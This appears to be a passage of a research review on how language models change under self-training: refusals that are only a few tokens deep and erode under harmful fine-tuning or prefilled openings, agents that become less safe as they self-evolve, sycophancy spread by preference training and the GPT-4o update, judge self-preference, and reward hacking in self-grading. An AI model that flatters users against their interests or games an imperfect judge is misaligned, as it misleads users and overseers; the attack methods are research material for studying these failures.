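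*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) explains why a change there could be so damaging. It found that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. On 330 harmful requests, the assistant Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The underlying base model, which had not gone through safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could succeed just by making that opening likely.

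Qi and colleagues also tested the reverse, making the safety-trained models start with the opening words of a harmful answer. The rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50% as they supplied more words. Ordinary safety training rarely covers this situation because people don't normally write examples that begin to explain a crime and then refuse, and a model that almost always opens with a refusal gets little training in recovering from other openings.

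Fine-tuning can remove the protection quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The probabilities of the first tokens changed most. This may help explain the later rounds of progressive misalignment, when the model was training on its own harmful answers, but it can't explain the version with only harmless prompts.

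The accumulation hypothesis does not explain why the model becomes more compliant. If "Excellent" at first left compliance the same or lowered it, repeating that effect should not raise it. The cue may first change the style of the opening. A model might replace "I'm sorry, but I can't" with something warmer and still decline, then begin to help only after it has lost the stock phrase. *EOPSA* (2026), a study of self-distillation for safety, reports that extra instructions in the teacher's prompt cause strong changes of style. But nobody has tested this account on progressive misalignment, and measuring where a model changed does not prove that the change there caused the harm.

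Qi and colleagues' two remedies would make a good test of the hypothesis. The first is a training loss that limits how far the probabilities of the first tokens can move. It made refusals more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and if the hypothesis is right, it should also slow progressive misalignment. The second trains the model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, so that safety no longer depends on the opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also intervenes early in the response, but it has the model assess the request and state a decision before answering. In its tests, most of the effect of training moved from a stock refusal phrase to that assessment.

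### Agents that write their own exercises

Refusals can also decline when models learn by solving tasks they invent themselves. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several such systems before and after self-training in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to mean unintended harm that arises as an agent changes itself. In Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between setting coding problems and solving them. In AgentGen, a model creates simulated environments and planning tasks for its own training.

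All the models in these two groups became less safe on the tests that Shao and colleagues reported. The team also ran Absolute-Zero's training for 200 steps on two models with 7 billion weights each, checked their safety every ten steps, and found that it declined gradually. A third system, SEAgent, learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks built around its recent failures. After self-training, it carried out some harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

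Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object in *SEABench* that comparing safety before and after self-evolution does not establish that self-evolution caused the failures, because chance or some other factor could be responsible. The steady decline over 200 steps makes chance less likely, but it doesn't show which part of the training did the harm. Absolute-Zero trained its models on code, and *Self-Jailbreaking* reports that harmless training in mathematical or coding reasoning can be enough to weaken safety. The models in that paper produced reasoning that justified complying, for example by assuming that somebody who asked how to steal credit card data was a security professional. A fair control for Absolute-Zero would train the same model for as long on coding problems written by people.

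Das and colleagues run each changing agent alongside a copy that cannot change, and look for cases in which only the changing agent fails. This gives better evidence about cause, but their agents edit instructions, memories and tools while their weights stay fixed, so it cannot establish what caused the decline in Shao and colleagues' self-trained models. Shao and colleagues also observed a large effect without training. When an agent read strategies drawn from its earlier coding tasks, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

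### Self-distillation that makes models safer

Self-distillation can also strengthen refusals. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) worked with reasoning models that had become less safe during earlier training. They added an instruction before each harmful prompt, saying that the prompt was harmful and the model should refuse. A frozen copy of the model answered these prompts, a safety classifier removed the unsafe answers, and the student trained on the rest with the instruction removed. The training data also included the model's ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

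Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers on the HarmBench test fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, while its average score on reasoning tests rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. The classifier Llama Guard 3 both filtered the data and judged three of the four safety tests, so some of the safety improvement may be specific to how that classifier labels answers.

The instruction accounted for much of the effect. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average error rate across four tests, three that measure harmful answers and one that measures needless refusals.

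| Training data for Qwen3-8B | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.6% |
| Its own filtered answers, written with the refusal instruction | 4.5% |
| Its own filtered answers, written without it | 21.3% |

The version without the instruction kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe. A prompt that the model handled safely half of the time had about a 3% chance of passing, while one it handled safely 99% of the time had a 95% chance. The data therefore consisted mostly of cases where the model had little left to learn.

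Lee and colleagues also tried on-policy self-distillation with the refusal instruction and a frozen teacher. For Qwen3-0.6B, the average error rate fell from 48.2% to 28.9%. Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, used a similar method and found that the largest updates were near the early tokens that determine whether the model complies. Training can thus add safety efficiently by changing a model's opening words, where safety is also easily lost.

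*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the recursive set-up. Its teacher is the current model after it has seen the user's next message. If a user complains that an answer was too long, for example, the teacher gives a lower probability to the padding. Training on about 14,000 real conversations raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of which answers a judge prefers, from 49.3% to 51.9%, and slightly improved its instruction-following. These are gains in helpfulness, and none of the main benchmarks measures refusals, so a decline in safety could have gone unnoticed.

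Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the training signal was close to zero when the user's next message had nothing to do with the answer, which seems at odds with the owl experiment. But such a small signal can still add up if it points the same way many times, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated one cue on the same 20 prompts. Messages in real conversations vary, so their stray effects may partly cancel out. Kleine Buening and colleagues do warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over repeated interactions, and that the method cannot distinguish good feedback from bad.

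Results also differ for other kinds of self-training. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tested seven methods that teach a model to give similar answers to related questions. They applied these methods to 108 deliberately misaligned models, and the outcomes varied widely.

### Why planted traits fade while refusals erode

Progressive misalignment can seem to conflict with the finding of Roe and colleagues that planted traits mostly stay level or fade when models train on their own output. The experiments differ in whether something pushes the model in the same direction every round and in whether each round builds on the last, and these differences could explain the apparent conflict.

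| Experiment | Steady push | Builds on the last round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues: restarted SFT on planted traits | No | Yes, through the data | Traits mostly level or fading |
| Roe and colleagues: restarted training on the model's own documents | No | Yes, through the data | Growth in only 12 of 270 trials |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues: "Excellent", frozen teacher | Yes, from the cue | No | Compliance did not rise |
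| Abdel Sadek and colleagues: "Excellent", recursive teacher | Yes, from the cue | Yes | Compliance reached 94% to 97% |
| Roe and colleagues: continued DPO | Yes, from the preference pairs | Yes | Several traits grew |

Large changes appeared reliably only when both conditions held. Lee and colleagues' run without the refusal instruction also fits this pattern, since it had no cue and only one round, and it barely changed the safety score.

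The two conditions do not explain why a cue about owls should weaken refusals in particular. Safety training added the refusals to a model that was otherwise inclined to answer, and Qi and colleagues' results suggest that they depend on a narrow range of opening words. A steady shift in almost any direction might therefore weaken them, while very few shifts would make a model superstitious. The instruction not to help is an exception because it shifts the model towards refusing. This explanation fits the evidence, but it comes from comparing studies with different models, traits and training methods. A direct test would be to plant one of Roe and colleagues' traits in a model and then run recursive self-distillation with an unrelated cue.

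Restarting does not undo what has accumulated in the data, so it may not protect refusals if the newest model keeps writing the data with the same cue in its prompt. Neither team tested this case.

The same uncertainty applies to character training. Open Character Training uses one round of self-distillation, and Dhoot and colleagues kept their teacher frozen, so neither matches the recursive set-up. But if a developer uses each finished student as the next teacher and puts the same constitution in its prompt again, the chain becomes recursive, with each step a full round of training. A constitution that tells the model when to refuse might protect refusals, as the instruction not to help did, but one that only asks for playful humour might not.

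## Sycophancy, and models that grade their own training data

Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. An assistant is sycophantic if it praises a business plan that will probably fail, or gives up a correct answer as soon as the user doubts it. Sycophancy is hard to keep out of a chain of models because people often like it, and judge models trained on people's choices may reward it.

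*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only if it endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction or qualification. A judge model first labels the user's claim, for example as valid, contested or unsupported, and then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 examples, the judge's verdict matched the majority of three human raters 92% of the time.

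An answer can be warm in tone and still disagree. "That sounds painful, but I think you were unfair to your sister" is kind without being sycophantic. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) therefore compares the stance a model takes when it replies to a user with the stance it takes when it assesses the same story independently. Its measure leaves out tone, politeness and empathy.

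A model is justified in changing its answer if the user has supplied a new fact or argument. To exclude such cases, *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) first establishes which side a model usually takes on an everyday question. The user then asks again, stating a preference for the opposite side but giving no new argument. If the model switches sides, this counts as sycophancy. This rule is slightly too strict, because good advice can depend on what the user wants.

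### How sycophancy enters a chain

A student can learn sycophancy from its teacher's examples. If 20% of the teacher's answers flatter the user, SFT trains the student to flatter at about the same rate, even if no judge rewards flattery. These answers are hard to filter out because they can be fluent, polite and mostly correct.

A simulated user who is too easily pleased can also lead to sycophancy. If this user thanks the assistant for everything and never asks "Are you sure?", the student gets no practice in defending a correct answer. If the user does object but the assistant always gives way, the student learns to do the same.

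The evidence for this second route is indirect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that refusals eroded when a simulated user gave only praise, but their tests did not measure sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. An earlier conversation that revealed a user's personality also raised inappropriate agreement, even when that conversation came from a different user. A developer who gives simulated users detailed life stories may therefore get more agreeable answers from the teacher, which the student would then learn from.

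Sycophancy can also come from the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values and picked 20, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, with a judge whose rubric either emphasised or suppressed one of these values. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasising rubrics showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those trained with the suppressing rubrics.

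That is a small effect for values selected to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values moved sycophancy in both directions. But the selected values all sound desirable, so a developer could easily write "supportive" into a constitution, use the constitution as a grading rubric and end up rewarding agreement.

### When preference training increases it

Many researchers blame sycophancy on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is trained to earn a high reward from that model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which RLHF makes sycophancy worse.

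Suppose a user states a false belief, and some of the model's possible answers agree while others correct it. By the formula behind DPO, the best solution for a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ changes the odds of an agreeing answer by the factor

$$k=\frac{\mathbb E\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb E\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}\big]},$$

where the averages are over the original model's answers. Sycophancy on that prompt grows if $k$ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. When the penalty is strong and the model changes little, the condition becomes simpler: sycophancy grows if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones.

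With a weaker penalty, a few high-scoring answers can determine which behavior becomes more common. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing answers get 0 and 10% get 3. Corrections get a higher average reward, and with $\beta=2$ training makes them more common. With $\beta=1$, training gives the rare high scores so much weight that agreement becomes more common instead.

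Shapira and colleagues traced the reward gap back to the human choices. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, the average gap has the same sign as the average of

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P},$$

where $P$ is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair. A simple majority is not enough. If $P$ is 60% in nine pairs out of ten but 1% in the tenth, corrections still earn the higher average reward.

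Raters may prefer agreement because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that the bias is strongest when the people who rate the answers also wrote the questions. Data from Bhattacharjee and colleagues fits this, though it doesn't prove it. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions, the preferred answer to an invalid moral or interpersonal claim was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. This margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers played the user, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture differing values.

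Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with the models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring of several answers then increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

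Their proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda=\max(0,\;\beta\log k).$$

If $k$ is above 1, this brings it back to exactly 1. It changes the trained model's behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, less than any other way to stop agreement from growing. A developer can also use a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief.

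Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, but they cite earlier work that reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. The correction also needs a reliable way to detect false beliefs and agreement with them. A model trained against an imperfect detector might learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as by leaving out an inconvenient fact.

### Sycophancy that is already there

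Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open models whose developers had published a version from every stage of training. The table gives the sycophancy scores in percent, where higher is worse.

| Test | Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
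| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
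| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user pushes back. In the opinion test, the user describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports, so a neutral model would side with the user 50% of the time. ELEPHANT measures how much a model protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

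Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. In every case, the score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was at least 92% of the score after preference training and at least 85% of the final score. The largest rise after SFT, 11.7 points in OLMo's opinion score, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which was not one of the suspected sources.

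SFT raised the opinion and ELEPHANT scores, but all three models had lower SycEval scores after SFT than as base models. For SmolLM3, however, SFT itself more than doubled the SycEval score, which had dropped to 24.5% in a stage between pretraining and SFT. Some of the rise on ELEPHANT may be warmth, because that test also counts emotional validation and indirect advice as sycophancy.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They identified a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference examples scored about the same in two of the three model families, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. Some of the highest-scoring SFT data concerned personas and contained many words such as "glad" and "fun",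 so the measure may respond partly to a cheerful tone. A high score also doesn't prove that a dataset caused the sycophancy.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The condition that Shapira and colleagues derived can hold on a third of prompts and fail on the rest, and the average may then hardly change. In all three model families that Yang and colleagues studied, the chosen answers in the preference data also activated the sycophancy direction more strongly than the rejected ones.

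The theory of Shapira and colleagues implies that sycophancy can spread to a student that learns from a teacher's answers, even without further preference training. The teacher acquires the habit from its own reward, and SFT copies it to the student. Leaving preference training out of later generations would stop that source of growth, but it would not remove what the student has inherited. The results of Yang and colleagues add to the case for checking the teacher's answers. If most of the habit is in place after SFT, a better reward model at the next stage would come too late to prevent it, so the developer should check the examples before training the student on them.

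Yang and colleagues also point out that frontier models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had already been through preference training. The small models may therefore have picked up the effects of another company's preference training during SFT. Since frontier developers do not publish their full training recipes, Yang and colleagues can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that training.

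### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a released assistant is GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

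OpenAI initially said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account described a combination of changes, including an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changes involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

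Changes that each look harmless can add up to this. Suppose the main reward scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, and each of three new signals scores agreement 0.2 higher than corrections. Corrections still lead by 0.3 with one new signal and by 0.1 with two. With all three, agreement leads by 0.1, so the condition for growth holds, although no single change would have met it. These numbers are invented because OpenAI published no measurements of its rewards.

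The thumbs data came from the same people who had written the questions, and Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias in that situation. OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training a version without the new reward, so it is unknown how much the thumbs data contributed to the sycophancy.

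OpenAI's tests also failed to stop the release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's tests before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the model because the user data were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. A test based on user approval was unlikely to catch the problem, because it had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release.

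The episode shows how sycophancy could enter a chain, though it involved only one update and so doesn't show sycophancy growing over generations. OpenAI writes that its training after pretraining starts with SFT on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". If a sycophantic model wrote some of those responses, it could make the next model sycophantic too, even if the company had already fixed the reward. Neither account mentions reuse of the withdrawn version's answers.

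### Keeping the better of two answers

A judge with only a mild preference for agreement can change a model considerably over several rounds. The earlier calculation for a judge that keeps one of two answers covered a habit that was still rare. For a common one, let $p_n$ be the share of agreeable answers after $n$ rounds, and let $q$ be the probability that the judge picks the agreeable answer when only one of the two is agreeable. If the next model reproduces the share found among the winners, the share after another round is

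$$p_{n+1}=p_n^2+2p_n(1-p_n)\,q=p_n+(2q-1)\,p_n(1-p_n).$$

Suppose $q=0.6$ and half of the answers are agreeable at the start. In the first round, 25% of pairs contain two agreeable answers. Another 50% are mixed, and the judge picks the agreeable answer in 60% of those, which adds 30%. The share of agreeable answers rises from 50% to 55%, then to 60%, 65%, 69% and, after the fifth round, 74%.

| Agreeable answer wins a mixed pair | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
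|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 45% | 26% | 11% |
| 52.5% of the time | 51% | 56% | 62% |
| 60% of the time | 55% | 74% | 89% |

A developer who samples four answers and has the judge run a knockout gets two rounds of growth in one.

A figure of 60% is realistic for human raters. In the HH-RLHF data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, so people chose the more agreeable answer in 59% of the pairs where the two differed in agreeableness. The figure was also 59% in Chatbot Arena, and it was 52.5% in Community Alignment. However, much of that agreement was appropriate, and the example doesn't distinguish between agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one.

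Average agreement can also fall while sycophancy grows on some prompts. Suppose that every user is mistaken, and that the judge favours agreement by 60 to 40 on 35% of prompts and correction by the same margin on the rest. If the model learns to treat the two groups differently, after five rounds agreement rises to 74% on the first group and falls to 26% on the second. Overall agreement falls from 50% to 43%, so a developer who tracked only that number would think the chain was becoming less sycophantic.

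### Judges that favour their own answers and their students

Using a more careful judge model may not solve the problem, because judges have biases of their own. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found that they still favoured long, sycophantic and overconfident answers, as well as the styles of particular models.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers it wrote. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues linked it to a model's ability to recognise its own summaries of news articles. But a judge may also pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues separated these explanations by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If difficulty is the only cause, the judge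 should favour the replacement about as often as its own answer.

About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance in this comparison. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% of being better, but gave other models' wrong answers a higher one. Some bias was real, as on AlpacaEval, where Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers a probability of 43.5%, 22.9 points more than it gave comparable answers from other models.

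Studies disagree about how much recognition contributes to self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference disappeared when the judge didn't know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even if the label was false. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the bias persisted with detailed rubrics and was stronger for answers that the judge identified as its own. Hiding the author's name is therefore an easy precaution, but it may not be enough if the judge can recognise the text.

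A judge can also favour answers from a student that learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts and trained students on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student. If a student's teacher gives it a 60% win rate and the other judge gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

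With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The missing effect in the last pair may mean that these two models have similar tastes. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score also depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between judge and writer of the training data | Leakage score |
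|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer is a student of the judge, and answers new prompts | 22.3% |
| The writer is a student of the judge, and answers the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows describe a chain of two distillations. A teacher trained one Mistral model, which then wrote the training data for another. The original teacher still favoured the second student almost as much as the first. A developer who tests each generation with the original teacher could therefore mistake similarity to the teacher for preserved quality.

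The leakage was greater on subjective questions than on mathematics, which is a problem for tests of character because they rely on subjective judgments. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing, so recognition does not explain their bias toward those students. A small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, and rewriting the answers to remove style or formatting reduced the leakage.

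The training method also made a large difference. The score was 23.6% after SFT on the teacher's answers but 5.2% when the teacher only chose between answers for DPO. Li and colleagues adjusted the judge's scores using a separate set of examples, which cut their measure of biased mistakes from 17.8 to 7.3. The three main judges date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

### When a model grades itself

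In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the writer and the judge are the same model. The model writes several answers, scores them and trains on its own preferences, and the improved model then repeats the process. Constitutional AI had already used a model's own comparisons as a reward, but self-rewarding training lets the judge change along with the model.

Self-preference does little harm here, because the same model wrote all the answers. The danger is a blind spot that the writer and the judge share. Training rewards answers with flaws the judge misses, so those answers become more common. This is a form of over-optimisation, in which a model trained to satisfy an imperfect judge improves its score without improving its answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) cites 2023 work by Gao and colleagues, who measured how real quality fell as a reward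 model's score rose.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately biased judges toward certain words, formats, tones or self-praise. When the bias was toward certain words or self-praise, the biased score kept rising while an unbiased score fell or levelled off. In two of the eight set-ups, the model never exploited the bias, perhaps because it produced the favoured behaviour too rarely for training to reinforce it.

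Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested self-grading on school mathematics problems with known answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each question, judged them without seeing the solution, and was then trained by DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the share of test answers that the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct had stayed at about 20%, which made the judge's score almost useless as a measure of correctness.

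The low accuracy was deliberate, as Zhou had the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. This matters because a judge can overestimate a model only on the answers it gets wrong. If accuracy is $a$, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy can be at most

$$1-a.$$

When the model could reason step by step and got about 84% right, the gap was only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, where it was also usually right, self-grading caused no inflation. The risk is therefore highest for tasks the model often fails, but inflation isn't certain even then. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the judge's scores became inflated in three of five runs.

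Adding more judges did not solve the problem. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma that accepted an answer only if all three agreed still passed 55% of the wrong answers after self-grading, up from 44% before. Training the model to satisfy the whole panel made the problem worse, and a larger Qwen judge not used in training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. As with voting among copies, a panel helps only if its members make different mistakes.

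Zhou found that changing the order of the judge's steps was a better remedy. When the judge was only told to recompute the solution, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the answer it was judging throughout. In a separate experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and accepted that answer only if it matched its own. Training with this judge as the reward prevented the inflation but did not make the model more accurate.

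This method needs answers that a program can compare exactly, and Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work. For sycophancy, a judge might first write its own view of a question with the user's opinion removed, then check whether the assistant's answer had shifted towards that opinion. Zhou's experiments don't test this version, which would also depend on the judge's own knowledge. In Zhou's programming test, where the judge chose the best of 16 solutions, committing to its own solution first narrowed the gap between its verdicts and the true results for every judge with more than 1.7 billion weights. For the judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

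## Synthetic conversations that drift away from real ones

In a synthetic dialogue, a model writes both the user's messages and the assistant's, so a developer can produce thousands of conversations without involving people. These conversations often drift into subjects and styles that are rare when an assistant talks with a person. The drift happens within a single conversation, with no change to the model's weights. It becomes a problem for a chain if training on such conversations makes the next model talk in the same odd way to ordinary users. There is much stronger evidence that conversations drift than that training passes the drift on.

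### Why a model's conversation with itself is different

A real user usually comes to an assistant with a problem. Someone in a dispute with a landlord, for example, knows what the landlord's letter said, gets impatient with long answers and leaves once the problem is solved. A model writing the user's part has no letter or problem to work from unless the developer invents them. It also writes in its own style, so the assistant's next reply continues text that already sounds like the assistant.

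Small tendencies can then feed back from one message to the next, as inherited errors do from one generation to the next. Suppose we could measure the warmth of a message, and a model always answered a message of warmth $w$ with one of warmth $1+0.9w$. If two copies talk and the first message has a warmth of 1, the tenth has 6.5, and the level eventually settles at 10. If the first message has a warmth of 20, the level falls to 10 instead. Researchers call such a level an attractor, meaning a state that a process approaches from many starting points. If a person replaces one copy and returns only 30% of the assistant's warmth, the assistant's replies level off at about 1.4. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a model that is moderate with people can become effusive when it talks to a copy of itself.

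*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites a real example of such feedback, in which models that repeatedly paraphrased a text ended up alternating between two versions.

The roles can be unnatural too. In Open Character Training, both copies of the model spoke as the assistant, so neither needed help. This may be one reason why the speakers in such conversations so often end up talking about themselves.

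### Conversations between copies of Claude

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report on the model's behaviour and safety tests. It describes open-ended conversations between two copies of the model. In 90% to 100% of them, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and used spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or almost empty messages that stood for silence.

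In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic called the spiritual ending of such conversations the "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training. Talk about consciousness occurred in 90% or more of conversations. Ko and Geiping apply that figure to the whole progression, but Anthropic reported the spiritual endings only in "most" conversations.

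When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they rarely reached the spiritual stage. Much of the strangeness may therefore come from making a model continue a conversation past its natural end.

Giving the speakers a task reduces the problem but does not remove it. In automated safety tests where Claude had a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. Claude began with a plan for a hidden criminal network and ended with short lines in the style of Buddhist verse. These tests resemble most synthetic training data more closely than the open-ended conversations do, because developers normally give the speakers a task.

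Newer Claude models end conversations with themselves differently from older ones. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a page of notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures from 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long.

| Model | Type of ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Messages shrink to single emojis | about 65% |
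| Claude Opus 4.6 | Messages shrink to single emojis | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Messages shrink to single emojis | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to stop | 55% |

Consciousness was the most common topic in Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, at about 72%, while about half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty. The endings also changed between these models, but the tendency to get stuck remained. A developer who filtered synthetic dialogues only for spiritual language would miss the newer forms.

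### Which other models drift, and where to

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports the same kind of experiment on seven models from six developers. Each conversation started with "Hello!", had no task and ran for 60 messages. A judge model sorted the conversations into six phases, and the researchers counted the last two, spiritual convergence and a collapse into symbols, as bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

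Bliss endings are therefore not unique to Claude, nor are they universal. The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with the claim in *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* that these endings disappear from version 4.5 onwards, but that claim was based on other models. The studies also classify endings differently, so an exchange of emojis could count as bliss in one and as emoji collapse in the other. The different definitions do not explain every discrepancy, however, because Haiku 4.5 usually collapsed into emojis in Anthropic's experiment but seldom reached the symbolic phase here.

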